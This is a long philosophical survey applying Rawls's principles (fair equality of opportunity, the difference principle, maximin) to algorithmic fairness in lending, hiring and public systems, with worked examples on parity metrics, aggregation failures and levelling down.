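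A model can affect freedom of speech even when its official purpose is something else. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, describe a hiring program that has no access to applicants' disability status but uses social media for background checks. It could use the groups someone joins or the subjects they post about to infer that they are disabled. Disabled people would then have a reason to avoid those groups and subjects. The program might pass a fairness test and still violate freedom of speech and association, according to the paper. It is less clear whether a website restricts a basic liberty when its software deletes a comment, because the commenter can usually publish it elsewhere.

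Nobody has a basic liberty to receive a loan or a particular job, so lending and hiring mostly come under Rawls's second principle. In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) puts hiring and education under the first part of that principle, fair equality of opportunity, because they control access to positions in society. He puts lending under the other part, the difference principle.

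Buijsman's lending example comes from a study of mortgage applications. A program trained to be less biased approved 165% more applications from black applicants, but their average loan fell by 36% and the overall false positive rate rose by 362%. Buijsman would judge the change by its net effect on black applicants, including those who got loans they could not repay. If black applicants were better off on balance, he would consider the loss of accuracy justified.

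The boundary is not always this clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats bank lending for investment as a matter of equal opportunity, since a business loan can open a career much as a job does. Buijsman himself says health care could fall under either heading, because people need to be healthy to compete for positions. An engineer who wants to follow Rawls's order may have to settle such questions case by case.

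### Never favoring the worse applicant

Fair equality of opportunity entered machine learning in a narrower form than Rawls gave it. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) first circulated as "Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning". It studies a lender or employer who chooses among new applicants in every round and learns how good an applicant is only after choosing them. Ordinary learning programs sometimes pick a weaker applicant to gather information. A companion paper, *Fairness in Learning*, forbids this even while the program is uncertain who is better.

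If q(x) is the expected quality of an applicant with features x, and πₜ(x) is that applicant's chance of selection in round t, the rule is

if q(x) ≥ q(x′), then πₜ(x) ≥ πₜ(x′)

The program must satisfy this in every round, with high probability. It calculates a range of plausible qualities for each applicant and gives people with overlapping ranges the same chance. Suppose three applicants have ranges of 60–70, 68–78 and 76–86. The middle range overlaps both of the others, so all three applicants must have the same chance, even though the third is almost certainly better than the first. This caution lowers the quality of the applicants the program picks. When it picks one of k applicants in each of T rounds, the guaranteed limit on the total loss grows roughly in proportion to k√T, so the average loss per round still shrinks toward zero as the program learns.

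The rule protects individuals, whereas the equal opportunity metric of Hardt and colleagues compares averages between groups. But the rule concerns only how good applicants are now. Joseph and colleagues say that it does not correct for past inequities or biased data. If two applicants have the same talent but only one went to a good school, the program may choose that one every time.

This is closer to what philosophers call formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents", under which anyone may apply and the most qualified applicant gets the position. This rule is even weaker in one respect, because picking applicants by lottery would satisfy it, since everyone would have the same chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lottery violates formal equality of opportunity if the employer had a practical way to tell who was better.

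### Effort and circumstance

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, try to find out which parity metrics fit Rawls's principle. They borrow economists' division of everything that affects a person's prospects into circumstance and effort. Circumstance, c, covers whatever should not affect the outcome, such as race or family wealth. Effort, e, is broader than in ordinary use and covers everything that may justify inequality, including talent. Society has to decide what goes into each category.

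A policy satisfies the Rawlsian condition if people with the same effort face the same distribution of utility, whatever their circumstances:

F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

where F is the share of such people whose utility is u or less. To apply this to a prediction, Heidari and colleagues define a person's utility as A − D. A is what the person gets from the model, and D is what their effort entitles them to. Different choices of A and D produce different metrics, with Y as the true outcome and Ŷ as the prediction.

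| Metric | D | A | Type of equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | Y | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | (Ŷ − Y)² | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity (for both kinds of prediction) | Ŷ | Y | Luck-egalitarian |

In lending, an applicant who would repay can be assigned a utility of 0 if the lender approves them and −1 if it rejects them. One who would default gets 1 if approved and 0 if rejected. Equalised odds then means that each type of applicant has the same distribution of utilities in every group, because this makes the true and false positive rates the same across groups.

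The result assumes that the true outcome, Y, measures what people are responsible for. Someone who would default because of a poor education is then held as accountable as someone who would default out of carelessness. Heidari and colleagues warn that true outcomes may reflect past injustice, and that nobody should use the result to justify equalised odds without checking this assumption. Statistical parity and equal accuracy instead require assuming that everyone is equally deserving.

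Luck egalitarians go further than Rawls in trying to remove the effects of luck. Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants, using years of education to measure effort.

| Applicant | Years of education | Rank within own gender |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1st |
| Anna | 3 | 2nd |
| Bob | 5 | 2nd |
| Ben | 7 | 1st |

Under this Rawlsian condition, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects because they have the same education. A luck egalitarian who follows the economist John Roemer would compare ranks instead, so Alice and Ben should have the same prospects, and Bob might get a worse job than Alice.

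Rawls might not accept the view the example attributes to him. Heidari and colleagues note that the Rawlsian condition makes sense only if circumstances do not affect effort. If sexism kept Alice and Anna out of school, years of education do not meet this requirement, and Rawls would want to know how far each of the four would have gone with equal schooling.

Predictive parity is luck-egalitarian if the prediction itself is used as the measure of effort. Heidari and colleagues compare this with drunk driving, where the law holds equally dangerous drivers equally responsible whether or not they crash. The proof also assumes only two ranks, "approved" and "rejected". If ranks were percentiles, as in Roemer's theory, the result would generally not hold when approval rates differ between groups. For example, the lender described earlier approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B, so someone at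 the 60th percentile gets a loan in group A but not in group B.

On this account, the conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity is a conflict between two assumptions about what people are responsible for. Heidari and colleagues think that at most one of these assumptions is usually acceptable in a given setting, so there is rarely a moral reason to want both metrics.

For predictions that can take many values, the paper proposes maximizing the average utility of the worst-off group, subject to a limit on error. Its theory of equal opportunity thus results in a form of maximin. In a test on crime data from American communities, a method that closed the gaps in prediction errors between groups left the worst-off group with much lower utility. Heidari and colleagues invented the utility functions, so the test shows only that this can happen.

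### What happens before anyone is scored

Rawls's principle, unlike the equal opportunity metric, covers how people developed their talents. Arif Khan and colleagues explain why this matters through two weaknesses of formal equality of opportunity. An example from the philosopher Bernard Williams illustrates what they call the "before" problem. A society lets any child compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The "after" problem is that winners gain experience that helps them win again. Similarly, a borrower with bad credit may get a loan at such a high rate that they default, which makes their credit worse.

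Substantive equality of opportunity, which includes Rawls's version, gives people a fair chance to become qualified before a decision is made. A model that makes the decision comes too late to do this. Arif Khan and colleagues say that researchers have therefore reinterpreted Rawls as requiring the model to judge people by talent and motivation alone. If talent and motivation are equally common in every group, success rates should be equal too, which leads to statistical parity.

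Buijsman reaches a similar view by a different argument. Since Rawls wanted social origin to have no influence on people's prospects, the natural test is a causal one, such as whether an applicant would have got the job if she had grown up in a richer family. *RAWLSNET* (2021) applies a similar idea by altering Bayesian networks, which model how variables depend on one another, to encode fair equality of opportunity. But according to Buijsman, nobody has causal models accurate enough for many real situations, and mistakes in them are hard to notice. He suggests statistical parity as a substitute, possibly among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, and adds that it may be better to fix the underlying inequality and leave the algorithm unchanged.

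Arif Khan and colleagues prefer to treat each decision partly as a chance to develop people's skills. In one of their examples, a law firm sets a minimum standard and draws lots for interviews among all the certified paralegals who meet it. This would spread experience more widely than always choosing the strongest résumé, but it would not help people who could not afford the certificate, so the "before" problem remains for them. For bank loans, Khan and colleagues favor a mainly formal approach that does not use race or gender and relies on a test that is equally valid for every group.

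### A hiring decision that divides the two principles

Suppose a company hires 100 trainees a year from 1,000 applicants. Half the applicants come from rich families and half from poor ones, and the two groups have the same spread of talent and ambition. Because the rich applicants had better schooling, 160 of them are ready for the job, compared with 40 of the poor ones. A trainee who is ready brings in a surplus of $30,000 a year, and one who is not brings in $10,000. The government takes 40% of the surplus and divides it among the 100 worst-off people in the area, who are unskilled workers who did not apply.

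The company can use an output model to pick the applicants most ready for the job, or a background model to hire equal numbers from rich and poor families.

| | Output model | Background model |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees from rich families | 80 | 50 |
| Trainees from poor families | 20 | 50 |
| Share of ready applicants hired, rich | 50% | 31% |
| Share of ready applicants hired, poor | 50% | 100% |
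| Total surplus | $3.0 million | $2.8 million |
| Payment to each unskilled worker | $12,000 | $11,200 |

The difference principle favors the output model, because the unskilled workers each get $800 more under it. The output model also satisfies the equal opportunity metric, and even equalized odds, since it hires only applicants who are ready. But it gives applicants from rich families a 16% chance of a job and applicants from poor families a 4% chance, although the two groups are equally talented and ambitious on average. Fair equality of opportunity favors the background model, which gives both groups a 10% chance. Rawls gives fair equality of opportunity lexical priority over the difference principle, so the extra $800 cannot justify choosing the output model.

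The background model only imitates the result of fair schooling. Rawls would start with the schools. If they improved enough for 100 applicants from each background to be ready, the two models could select the same people. The conflict could also fade if trainees from poor families soon caught up. Until then, someone has to choose between better chances for talented poor applicants and more money for people who are poorer still.

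### Arneson's objection

Arneson thinks it is wrong to rank opportunity above the welfare of the worst-off. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines a society that lets companies hire whomever they like, taxes high incomes heavily and spends the money on the people at the bottom, who would be no better off under any other system. A company there denies a white woman a promotion because of her race and sex. She has done nothing to deserve this, but the people at the bottom did nothing to deserve being born with little talent, and they have less than she does. If protecting her would make them poorer, Arneson sees no reason to put her claim first. He suspects that people who do so still believe that talented people have a right to rewards.

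The unskilled workers in the hiring example could make the same complaint about their $800. Cost makes the objection stronger. Taylor (2004), in *Self-Realization and the Priority of Fair Equality of Opportunity*, reports a worry that this priority could become a "black hole" for resources, because bringing disadvantaged students up to the level of others may be very expensive. Educating the students likely to yield the highest return and then taxing them might help the poor more.

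Taylor nevertheless defends Rawls's ordering. Rawls gave only one brief argument for it, that people shut out of positions lose not only pay but also the self-realization that comes from doing skilled work well. Taylor builds on Rawls's Aristotelian Principle, which holds that people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities develop. Most people do this mainly at work, because jobs take up so much of their lives. Taylor argues that extra consumption cannot replace self-realization, because the pleasures of consumption fade into routine. He concludes that fair access to positions should rank above income, but only once a society has met people's urgent material needs. If the unskilled workers needed the $800 to have enough to eat, he would let them have it.

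Arneson replies that income and free time also help people realize themselves, and that a large gain in consumption can be worth more than a small gain in self-realization. He adds that if meaningful work is so valuable, justice should offer it to everyone, not just give equally talented people equal chances of getting it. In *Taking Self-Realization Seriously*, Loi (2013) argues that a concern for self-realization supports the difference principle more directly than it supports fair equality of opportunity, though he does not consider this a conclusive case against Rawls's ordering.

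These replies seriously weaken Taylor's argument. Under the background model, 30 more people from poor families get a skilled job, but 30 fewer people with rich parents do, so the total amount of self-realization through work may not change. The model's advantage is that it distributes chances more fairly. Some philosophers defend that on other grounds, for instance that fair access to positions, like equal liberty, supports people's self-respect. Arneson doubts this too. He argues that if there were good reasons to relax equal opportunity, people could accept the change without losing their status as equals.

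Rawls also allowed an exception when unequal opportunity would "enhance the opportunities of those with lesser opportunity". He could approve of the output model if it made the company grow so fast that it soon hired 60 people a year from poor families, more than the 50 under the background model. The payments to unskilled workers would still not count. Arneson objects that this gives too much weight to talented poor people and too little to those who have neither money nor talent.

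Late in life, Rawls doubted that opportunity should rank so high. He wrote in a footnote that a weaker priority or a weaker principle might be better, and added, "At present I do not know what is best here." Taylor notes that Rawls had defended the priority of liberty with great care and several arguments. Rawls's work therefore gives a much firmer reason to keep money out of decisions about detention than to reject the output model in hiring.

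## The case that the difference principle governs institutions, not single models

The proposals so far take principles that Rawls wrote for a whole society and apply them to one lender, court or employer at a time. Critics think this is a mistake, at least for the difference principle, which they say applies to the combined effect of laws, taxes, schools and markets on people's lives. They think a single model is too small a part of that to satisfy or violate the principle.

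### Rawls's reasons for starting with institutions

The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics center, stresses that Rawls meant his account of fairness to apply to the basic structure of society, which includes courts, property law and the family. A bank's rule for approving loans is not among his examples.

Rawls had practical reasons for this limit. When people produce and exchange goods over many years, what each person ends up with depends on countless agreements and choices. Nobody could track them all, and Rawls thought it a mistake to demand that every transaction be just when viewed in isolation. He held that if the rules are just and people follow them, the outcome is just too, much as the result of a series of fair bets is fair whoever wins.

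He later added in *The Basic Structure as Subject* that fair transactions can accumulate into unfair results. Suppose employers and workers bargain honestly for fifty years while wealth slowly collects in a few families. The next generation of workers then bargains from a much weaker position. No single employer could have foreseen or prevented this. Rawls therefore makes institutions such as taxes and inheritance law responsible for correcting it, which leaves individuals and companies free to pursue their own aims within the rules.

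This division of labor also helps Rawls against the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected that preserving any preferred pattern of wealth would require constant interference with voluntary exchanges. A tax that everyone knows about in advance interferes much less than an official who reviews every sale. A lender who tested each loan against the difference principle would be acting more like the official, and would rarely know enough to apply the principle. Buijsman, who wants to apply it to algorithms, admits that the necessary information is often missing, especially since the principle concerns long-term welfare. He thinks the principle is still useful because it identifies what designers should try to estimate.

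### How maximin in every decision can lower the minimum

The case against local use of the principle rests on more than Rawls's intentions. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that following maximin in every decision does not guarantee maximin overall. Suppose two committees award grants to the same two people, Ana and Ben, and each committee can choose equal or unequal grants.

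| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First committee, equal grants | 3 | 3 |
| First committee, unequal grants | 2 | 5 |
| Second committee, equal grants | 3 | 3 |
| Second committee, unequal grants | 5 | 2 |
| Total if both choose equal grants | 6 | 6 |
| Total if both choose unequal grants | 7 | 7 |

Under maximin, each committee should choose equal grants, because the lowest grant is then 3 instead of 2. Leximin and a plain preference for equality lead to the same choice. Yet Ana and Ben would both have been better off if the committees had chosen unequal grants.

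The unequal grants work out well because Ana loses in one round and Ben in the other. If uᵢᵣ is what person i gets in round r, then for any set of choices

minᵢ Σᵣ uᵢᵣ ≥ Σᵣ minᵢ uᵢᵣ

The left side is the lowest total, which someone who cares about the worst-off wants to raise. The right side is the sum of each round's lowest grant, which local maximin maximizes. Both sides are 6 for the equal grants, but for the unequal grants the left side is 7 and the right side is only 4. Local maximin therefore secures the best guaranteed minimum, but other choices may produce a higher actual minimum. This problem disappears if the same person, say Ana, comes last under every option in every round, because the committees could then follow maximin separately and still give her the highest possible total.

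The committees might seem able to solve the problem by looking at totals. The next table gives the lowest total for each pair of choices.

| | Second committee: equal | Second committee: unequal |
|---|---|---|
| First committee: equal | 6 | 5 |
| First committee: unequal | 5 | 7 |

If both committees start with equal grants, either one would lower the minimum to 5 by switching alone, so they have to switch together. Two well-meaning committees with full information could therefore stay at 6 until someone with authority over both stepped in, which is a good reason to give the principle to legislators.

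Local maximin can also protect the wrong person. Suppose Ben starts with savings of 10 and Ana with nothing. The second committee should now choose the unequal grants whatever the first one does, because they give Ana 5 instead of 3. Maximin applied to that round alone still recommends equal grants, because it treats Ben as the one to protect. Buijsman similarly objects that a proposed "MinMax fairness" standard for models does not single out the people who are worst-off in society as a whole. This error is easier to fix, because a committee that knows who is poor can correct it on its own.

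A 2025 forum post, *Towards Just AI Systems*, develops Franke's argument with a similar example about scholarships. In the first round, Dana gets 2 under both options, and Eli gets 2 or 5. In the second, Eli gets 2 under both, and Dana gets 2 or 6. The post assumes that the difference principle selects the equal option each time, which gives Dana and Eli a total of 4 each. The unequal options would have given Dana 8 and Eli 7.

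That assumption is doubtful. The lowest award is 2 under every option, so simple maximin ranks the options equally. Leximin, which Rawls endorsed for breaking ties, selects the unequal options, which give the better totals. The example works only against a stricter reading, on which an inequality is unjust unless it helps the worst-off person. The grants to Ana and Ben avoid this difficulty because the minimum differs in each round.

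*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a reply to Franke, moves the discussion from models to policy. It suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more about inequality, and it questions how practical Rawlsian principles are. Rawls designed the difference principle for institutions like taxes and basic income, so a follower of Rawls could accept the policy suggestion while rejecting the criticism of Rawlsian principles.

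### Bad luck that averages out, and bad luck that does not

*Towards Just AI Systems* uses a lottery to respond to a possible defense of local maximin, that counterexamples are rare in practice, where models make thousands of decisions. One model gives each person a benefit of 1, 2 or 5, with chances of 20%, 60% and 20%. Another gives 1, 2 or 3 with the same chances. After ten independent decisions, the average totals are 24 and 20. Even a person whose total is one standard deviation below average gets about 19.7 under the first model, compared with 18 under the second.

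The comparison has the same flaw as the scholarship comparison, since both models have a minimum of 1 and the first is never worse. To fix it, suppose the second model gives everyone 1.8 every time. Maximin then favors the second model in each decision. After ten decisions everyone has 18, whereas under the first model about 95% of people have at least 18 and the average is still 24. Someone who looks at representative people, as Rawls does, would probably prefer the first model.

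The result depends on independence. If the same people got the lowest benefit every time, a fifth of the population would end up with 10 under the first model, far below 18, and local maximin would have been right. Independence is often unrealistic. The post says that shocks in credit scoring spread to hiring platforms, which then affect insurance premiums. It counts this against local maximin too, because one system can undo what another achieves. But correlated bad luck also undermines the post's lottery argument, which needs bad luck to average out.

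Shared models are the extreme case. Suppose that ten lenders each turn away 20% of the applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are unrelated, such an applicant who tries all ten has about a one in ten million chance of being refused by every lender. If all ten lenders buy the same model, the chance is 20%. Every lender has a true positive rate of 0.8 in both cases, so an auditor who examined them one by one would find no difference.

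### Parity does not always add up either

This matters for parity metrics too. *Towards Just AI Systems* treats them as safer than maximin because two people who receive equal amounts in every transaction end up with equal totals. This reasoning holds for amounts but not for error rates. Suppose two lenders both satisfy equal opportunity, but their mistakes are unrelated in group A and fall on the same people in group B. This could happen if each lender has its own records on group A, while both rely on the same thin credit files for group B.

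| Share of reliable applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First lender refuses | 20% | 20% |
| Second lender refuses | 20% | 20% |
| Both lenders refuse | 4% | 20% |

A reliable member of group B is five times as likely to get no loan at all, although each lender treats the groups equally by its own metric.

Parity can fail even when everyone applies only once. If one lender approves 90% of reliable applicants in each group and another approves 50%, both satisfy equal opportunity. But if 80% of group A and 20% of group B apply to the more generous lender, the overall approval rates for reliable applicants are 82% in group A and 58% in group B.

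Philosophers have studied this difficulty outside computing. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, point out that two fair distributions can be unfair when combined, and two unfair ones can be fair. Wintein and Heilmann (2018), in *Theories of Fairness and Aggregation*, report that Paseau and Saunders proved this for every non-trivial theory of fairness, but they dispute that the result is so general. They say that some theories based on cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing what a group produces together, avoid the problem. The failure of fairness to aggregate is therefore a weak reason to prefer parity to maximin, though it is a better reason to check how several models together affect the same people.

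### Models as part of the basic structure

The strongest challenge to the institutional reading accepts that the difference principle governs institutions but holds that models are part of them. In 2022 the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that AI systems now help make up the basic structure. This is plausible for a risk score that judges consult on bail and sentencing. The courts belong to the basic structure, and a tool that shapes their decisions across many counties is part of how they work.

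Private models are harder to classify. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a problem for Rawls that applies to them. If institutions matter because they profoundly affect people's lives, then other things that do so, such as family customs and the pay that talented people demand, should matter too. If Rawls counts only coercive law, he needs another reason for that limit. A hiring model that thousands of employers use coerces nobody, but someone it always rejects may find it as hard to escape as a law.

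*Towards Just AI Systems* describes a hypothetical national system that meets both tests. It sets every household's income tax, pays its benefits and adjusts its health insurance premiums each month, and nobody can opt out. A defender of Rawls could argue that maximin belongs in this system's objective because the system functions as a tax code. The post replies that even this system is only one component of the basic structure, which Rawls assesses "as one scheme", and that its effects depend on housing, labor markets and other programs.

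The reply supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn in the post. A legislature that writes a tax code also controls only one component, and Rawls would hardly tell it to ignore the difference principle for that reason. It can estimate how employers and landlords will respond, and choose the code that leaves the poorest people best off after those responses. The designers of a national benefits system could do the same. But they could not replace this estimate with the highest error rate of any group, as minimax training does, because an error rate does not measure what happens to people elsewhere.

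Narayanan, who does not argue from Rawls, gives an example of a harm that exists only at this wider level. Employers use automated video interviews and personality games mostly to fill low-paid jobs in places such as shops and call centers, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build the tools. Lower-income applicants therefore bear most of the burden of performing for a machine. Each tool could still pass a bias audit, because the audit compares only the people who take the test, and the psychologists and engineers rarely do.

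The tools may not work well either. When reporters added a bookshelf to the background of a video, one tool gave it a much higher score. A parity metric cannot detect this weakness, because a tool that scored everyone at random would give every group the same rates.

### What a loan does to the next application

Even one lender can affect people's prospects over time. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a lender who balances its own losses against fairness, then meets the same borrowers again after its decisions have changed their credit scores. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score, and defaulting lowers it. In the paper's main lending example, a refusal leaves the score unchanged.

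One analysis of lending compares egalitarian fairness, which works like a parity metric, with Rawlsian fairness, which works like minimax training. Both measure the harm to each group, counting either all refusals or only refusals of applicants who would repay. Neither group's approval rate falls as the lender gives more weight to Rawlsian fairness, but giving more weight to egalitarian fairness can lower the advantaged group's rate.

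Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs it $400. The lender breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0. If repaying raises that chance to 85%, a second loan to the same person has an expected profit of $25. If the borrower defaults, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing more. The first loan is therefore worth an extra 0.8 × 25 = $20 later on, a gain that does not appear in data collected before the loan. In symbols, the gain is

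c(α⁺ − p*)

where c is the cost of a default, α⁺ is the chance of repayment after one success, and p* is the break-even chance.

A lender can therefore profit by approving people slightly below the 80% line. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under Rawlsian fairness and some further conditions, a lender who gives fairness little or no weight could have chosen a fairer policy that ends up at least as good for both sides and better for one. They also tested the model on American credit scores from white and black consumers, assuming how the scores would change after each decision. Small weights on fairness were again a poor choice when the lender counted only the results of loans it made.

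Borrowers do not always gain from a loan. If repaying adds 50 points to a credit score and defaulting removes 150, an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying can expect to gain 10 points, but one with a 70% chance can expect to lose 10. A lender that measures its success by accuracy may even benefit from a default, because the borrower's worse prospects make them a clearer case for refusal and so improve the lender's later predictions.

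These results support a local concern for the worst-served group more than Franke's argument does. But they concern one lender, and whether a loan helps depends on figures from outside the lender's model. A borrower who uses a loan for professional training gains more if jobs are available afterward, and one who defaults loses less if bankruptcy law is lenient.

### The same dispute in private law

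Lawyers disagree about a similar boundary in private law, which covers property, contracts and torts (wrongs for which one person can sue another). In *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin A Kordana*, Freeman (2024) describes his opponents as holding that Rawls's principles, including the difference principle, should determine and interpret all three. Freeman mostly agrees. He thinks the difference principle applies to much of property and contract law, but not to all of tort law. Samuel Scheffler has defended a position similar to that of Freeman's opponents, also with modest differences.

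A loan is a contract, so on any of these views the difference principle is relevant to lending. It could guide a legislature deciding how much interest lenders may charge or which data they may use. It does not follow that each loan must benefit the poorest people in society. A lender who obeys a just law of contract can still refuse a poor applicant, just as a shop may charge a poor customer its usual prices.

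The boundary is less clear when courts interpret the law. A judge who uses the difference principle to interpret an ambiguous clause is deciding a single case, but the decision may also set a rule for later ones. A scoring model that many lenders share partly resembles such a ruling, because whoever sets its threshold decides thousands of applications in advance. This suggests that how many people a rule covers, and how easily they can avoid it, may matter more than whether a legislature or a software company wrote it.

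### When the institutions are unjust

Rawls's division of labor lets companies leave helping the worst-off to taxes and schools, which is reasonable only if taxes and schools actually help them. In the previous section's hiring example, the company could choose the applicants who were readiest for the work, and the government passed 40% of the surplus on to unskilled workers. Without the tax, those workers would get nothing from the company's higher output, and the difference principle would no longer support choosing that hiring model.

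The philosopher Charles Mills thought this kind of gap was a general fault in Rawls. Rawls worked mostly on what he called ideal theory, the study of what a just society would look like if people complied with its principles. Mills objected that a theory starting from a society without racial oppression gives little guidance to societies shaped by that oppression, and may draw attention away from it. In *Egalitarian justice and machine learning*, Binns (2021) asks computer scientists whether they are trying to characterize injustice or to work out how to address it.

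Parity metrics are open to the same objection. They take one feature of a society without discrimination, such as equal approval rates, and require a model to reproduce it. This requirement does not show why the rates differ, who is responsible, or whether closing the gap in one model will help. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) similarly criticizes most research on algorithmic fairness for treating justice as a local problem of allocating resources.

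Tommie Shelby, defending Rawls against Mills, replies that people need ideal principles to recognize injustice and to know what a remedy should aim for. Under fair equality of opportunity, for example, a society is unjust if black children have worse prospects than equally talented white children, whether or not anyone now intends it. This seems a fair answer to the charge that Rawls has nothing to say about racism, but it is less helpful to a bank manager, who may agree about the ideal and still not know whether to approve more loans.

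Freeman's view of tort law offers one way to connect the ideal to such decisions. He applies the difference principle there mainly to economic torts in economies that do not already satisfy it, so the principle has a larger role when the surrounding institutions are unjust. Under a similar rule for algorithms, a lender would have to do little in a country with good schools and generous benefits, and more in a country without them. But this would give a public duty to unelected companies that may be no better at judging what the poorest people need.

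### What legislators and regulators would have to do

An institutional reading would change what data regulators collect. Auditors usually ask each company for its own model's error rates. To find people whom every lender refuses, a regulator would need to know which lenders use the same model or data, and to link their decisions about each applicant. Linking these records would put applicants' privacy at risk, but a government could reduce that risk by having an independent body do the matching and publish only totals.

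Legislators could then act on whichever part of the system causes the harm. *Towards Just AI Systems* suggests labor laws against exploitative scheduling software, public trusts to manage data, and purchasing rules that keep opaque programs out of welfare decisions. It also proposes a permanent way for the people affected to report new problems. Since Rawls ranks liberty and opportunity above income, a legislature that followed him would begin with systems that can take away people's freedom or shut them out of education and work.

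Rights of appeal may deserve more attention than they get in debates about metrics, because equal rates of false accusation between groups would not give anyone accused a hearing. Narayanan notes that governments have often used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, sometimes based on flawed data and with no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, a scandal over one such system led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign.

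Appeals can also do more for the worst-off than a better model. Suppose again that ten lenders share a model that turns away 20% of reliable applicants. An improved model that turned away 15% would help a quarter of those now rejected. If the law instead entitled anyone refused by all ten lenders to a review by a loan officer, and the officer approved half of the reliable applicants, the share of reliable applicants left without a loan would fall to 10%. The model's error rates would not change, so an audit of the model would show no improvement.

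## Whether equality may leave the worst-off worse off

Suppose a regulator must approve one of three models for the same task. Group B is the less advantaged group, and the regulator accepts for now that a model's error on each group is a reasonable indicator of how well it serves that group.

| Model | Error, group A | Error, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/20 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 25/25 | 25% | 25% | None |
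| 5/18 | 5% | 18% | 13 points |

A parity metric selects the 25/25 model because it has no gap. The difference principle, applied to error, selects the 5/18 model because group B does best under it, although its gap is the widest. If each group has 1,000 members, the 25/25 model makes 70 more mistakes about group B than the 5/18 model and 200 more about group A. Even if the regulator allowed gaps of up to 10 points, the 10/20 model would pass and the 5/18 model would fail, although both groups do better under the 5/18 model.

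A related problem in philosophy is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone. Derek Parfit used it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) repeats his example of a government that ends inequality in public housing by abolishing public housing. Most egalitarians can avoid the objection because they care about welfare as well as equality, but a parity metric measures only equality.

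Moving from the 10/20 model to the 25/25 model is worse than levelling down, because it harms group B, the worse-off group, as well as group A. Experiments show that parity constraints sometimes make both groups worse off.

### How software closes a gap

A parity constraint requires groups to be equal but does not set the level. A lender satisfies statistical parity by approving any share of applicants, from none to all, as long as the share is the same in each group. Engineers usually set the level by choosing the most accurate model that meets the constraint.

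Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why this tends to make the better-served group worse off. Every model makes some uncertain predictions, and changing them reduces accuracy only slightly. The way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to change uncertain predictions in both groups, in opposite directions. In their example, a program that predicts lung cancer misses more cases among black patients. Its designers can flag more black patients with uncertain predictions as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some needless scans. Once they decide that further flags would reduce accuracy too much, they can still close any remaining gap by marking white patients with uncertain predictions as low risk. The program then misses cancers in white patients that it would have caught, without helping any black patients.

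One study tested Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit, on the Adult income data. The tests required equal rates of positive predictions, then equal true positive rates, then equal true negative rates. Each time, the gap narrowed because the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the other group's fell. A method from IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, had the same effect.

The worse-off group gained in these tests, so a follower of the difference principle could not object that parity had harmed it, but could object that the other group's loss was unnecessary. Mittelstadt and colleagues raised women's rate of positive predictions to the same level as under parity without changing men's rate. The two results rank equally under the simple difference principle, but the second ranks higher under leximin because it spares men the loss. This option exists only because nothing limits the number of positive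 predictions a model can make. If an employer has 100 jobs to fill, one group can gain only if another loses, which is redistribution rather than levelling down.

The pattern does not seem to depend on the toolkit. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) consider every rule for yes-or-no decisions. A rule is on the Pareto frontier if the decision-maker cannot get a better fairness score without giving up some of its own benefit. They prove that, for a wide range of fairness scores, every rule on the frontier applies a separate threshold to each group. On the Adult data, reducing the gap in positive predictions to 5 points meant lowering the threshold for one sex and raising it for the other. A competing training method without access to people's sex produced roughly the same pattern, so deleting the group label does not reliably prevent it.

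### When every group loses

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found a worse result with large neural networks. They trained networks to recognize 13 features, such as smiling or wearing eyeglasses, in photographs of celebrities, and compared people labelled male with everyone else. All seven existing fairness methods they tested lowered accuracy for the worse-served group. The table compares ordinary training, one of those seven methods, which penalizes unequal true positive rates, and their own method, which creates extra training images for whichever group the network serves worst.

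| | Ordinary training | Penalty for a gap | Extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, better-served group | 94.46% | 94.42% | 94.44% |
| Accuracy, worse-served group | 90.14% | 87.86% | 90.36% |
| Higher true positive rate | 73.88% | 56.11% | 74.06% |
| Lower true positive rate | 61.34% | 52.34% | 59.78% |
| Gap in true positive rates | 12.54 points | 3.77 points | 14.28 points |

The penalty closed most of the gap by making the network miss more in both groups. Someone who saw only the last row would call the penalty a success. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, fairness reports tend to give only the difference between groups, which hides who gained and who lost.

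As with minimax training of large models, this probably happens because the penalty has nothing useful to correct once a network fits its training photographs perfectly. The gap on new photographs can still shrink if the network performs worse overall.

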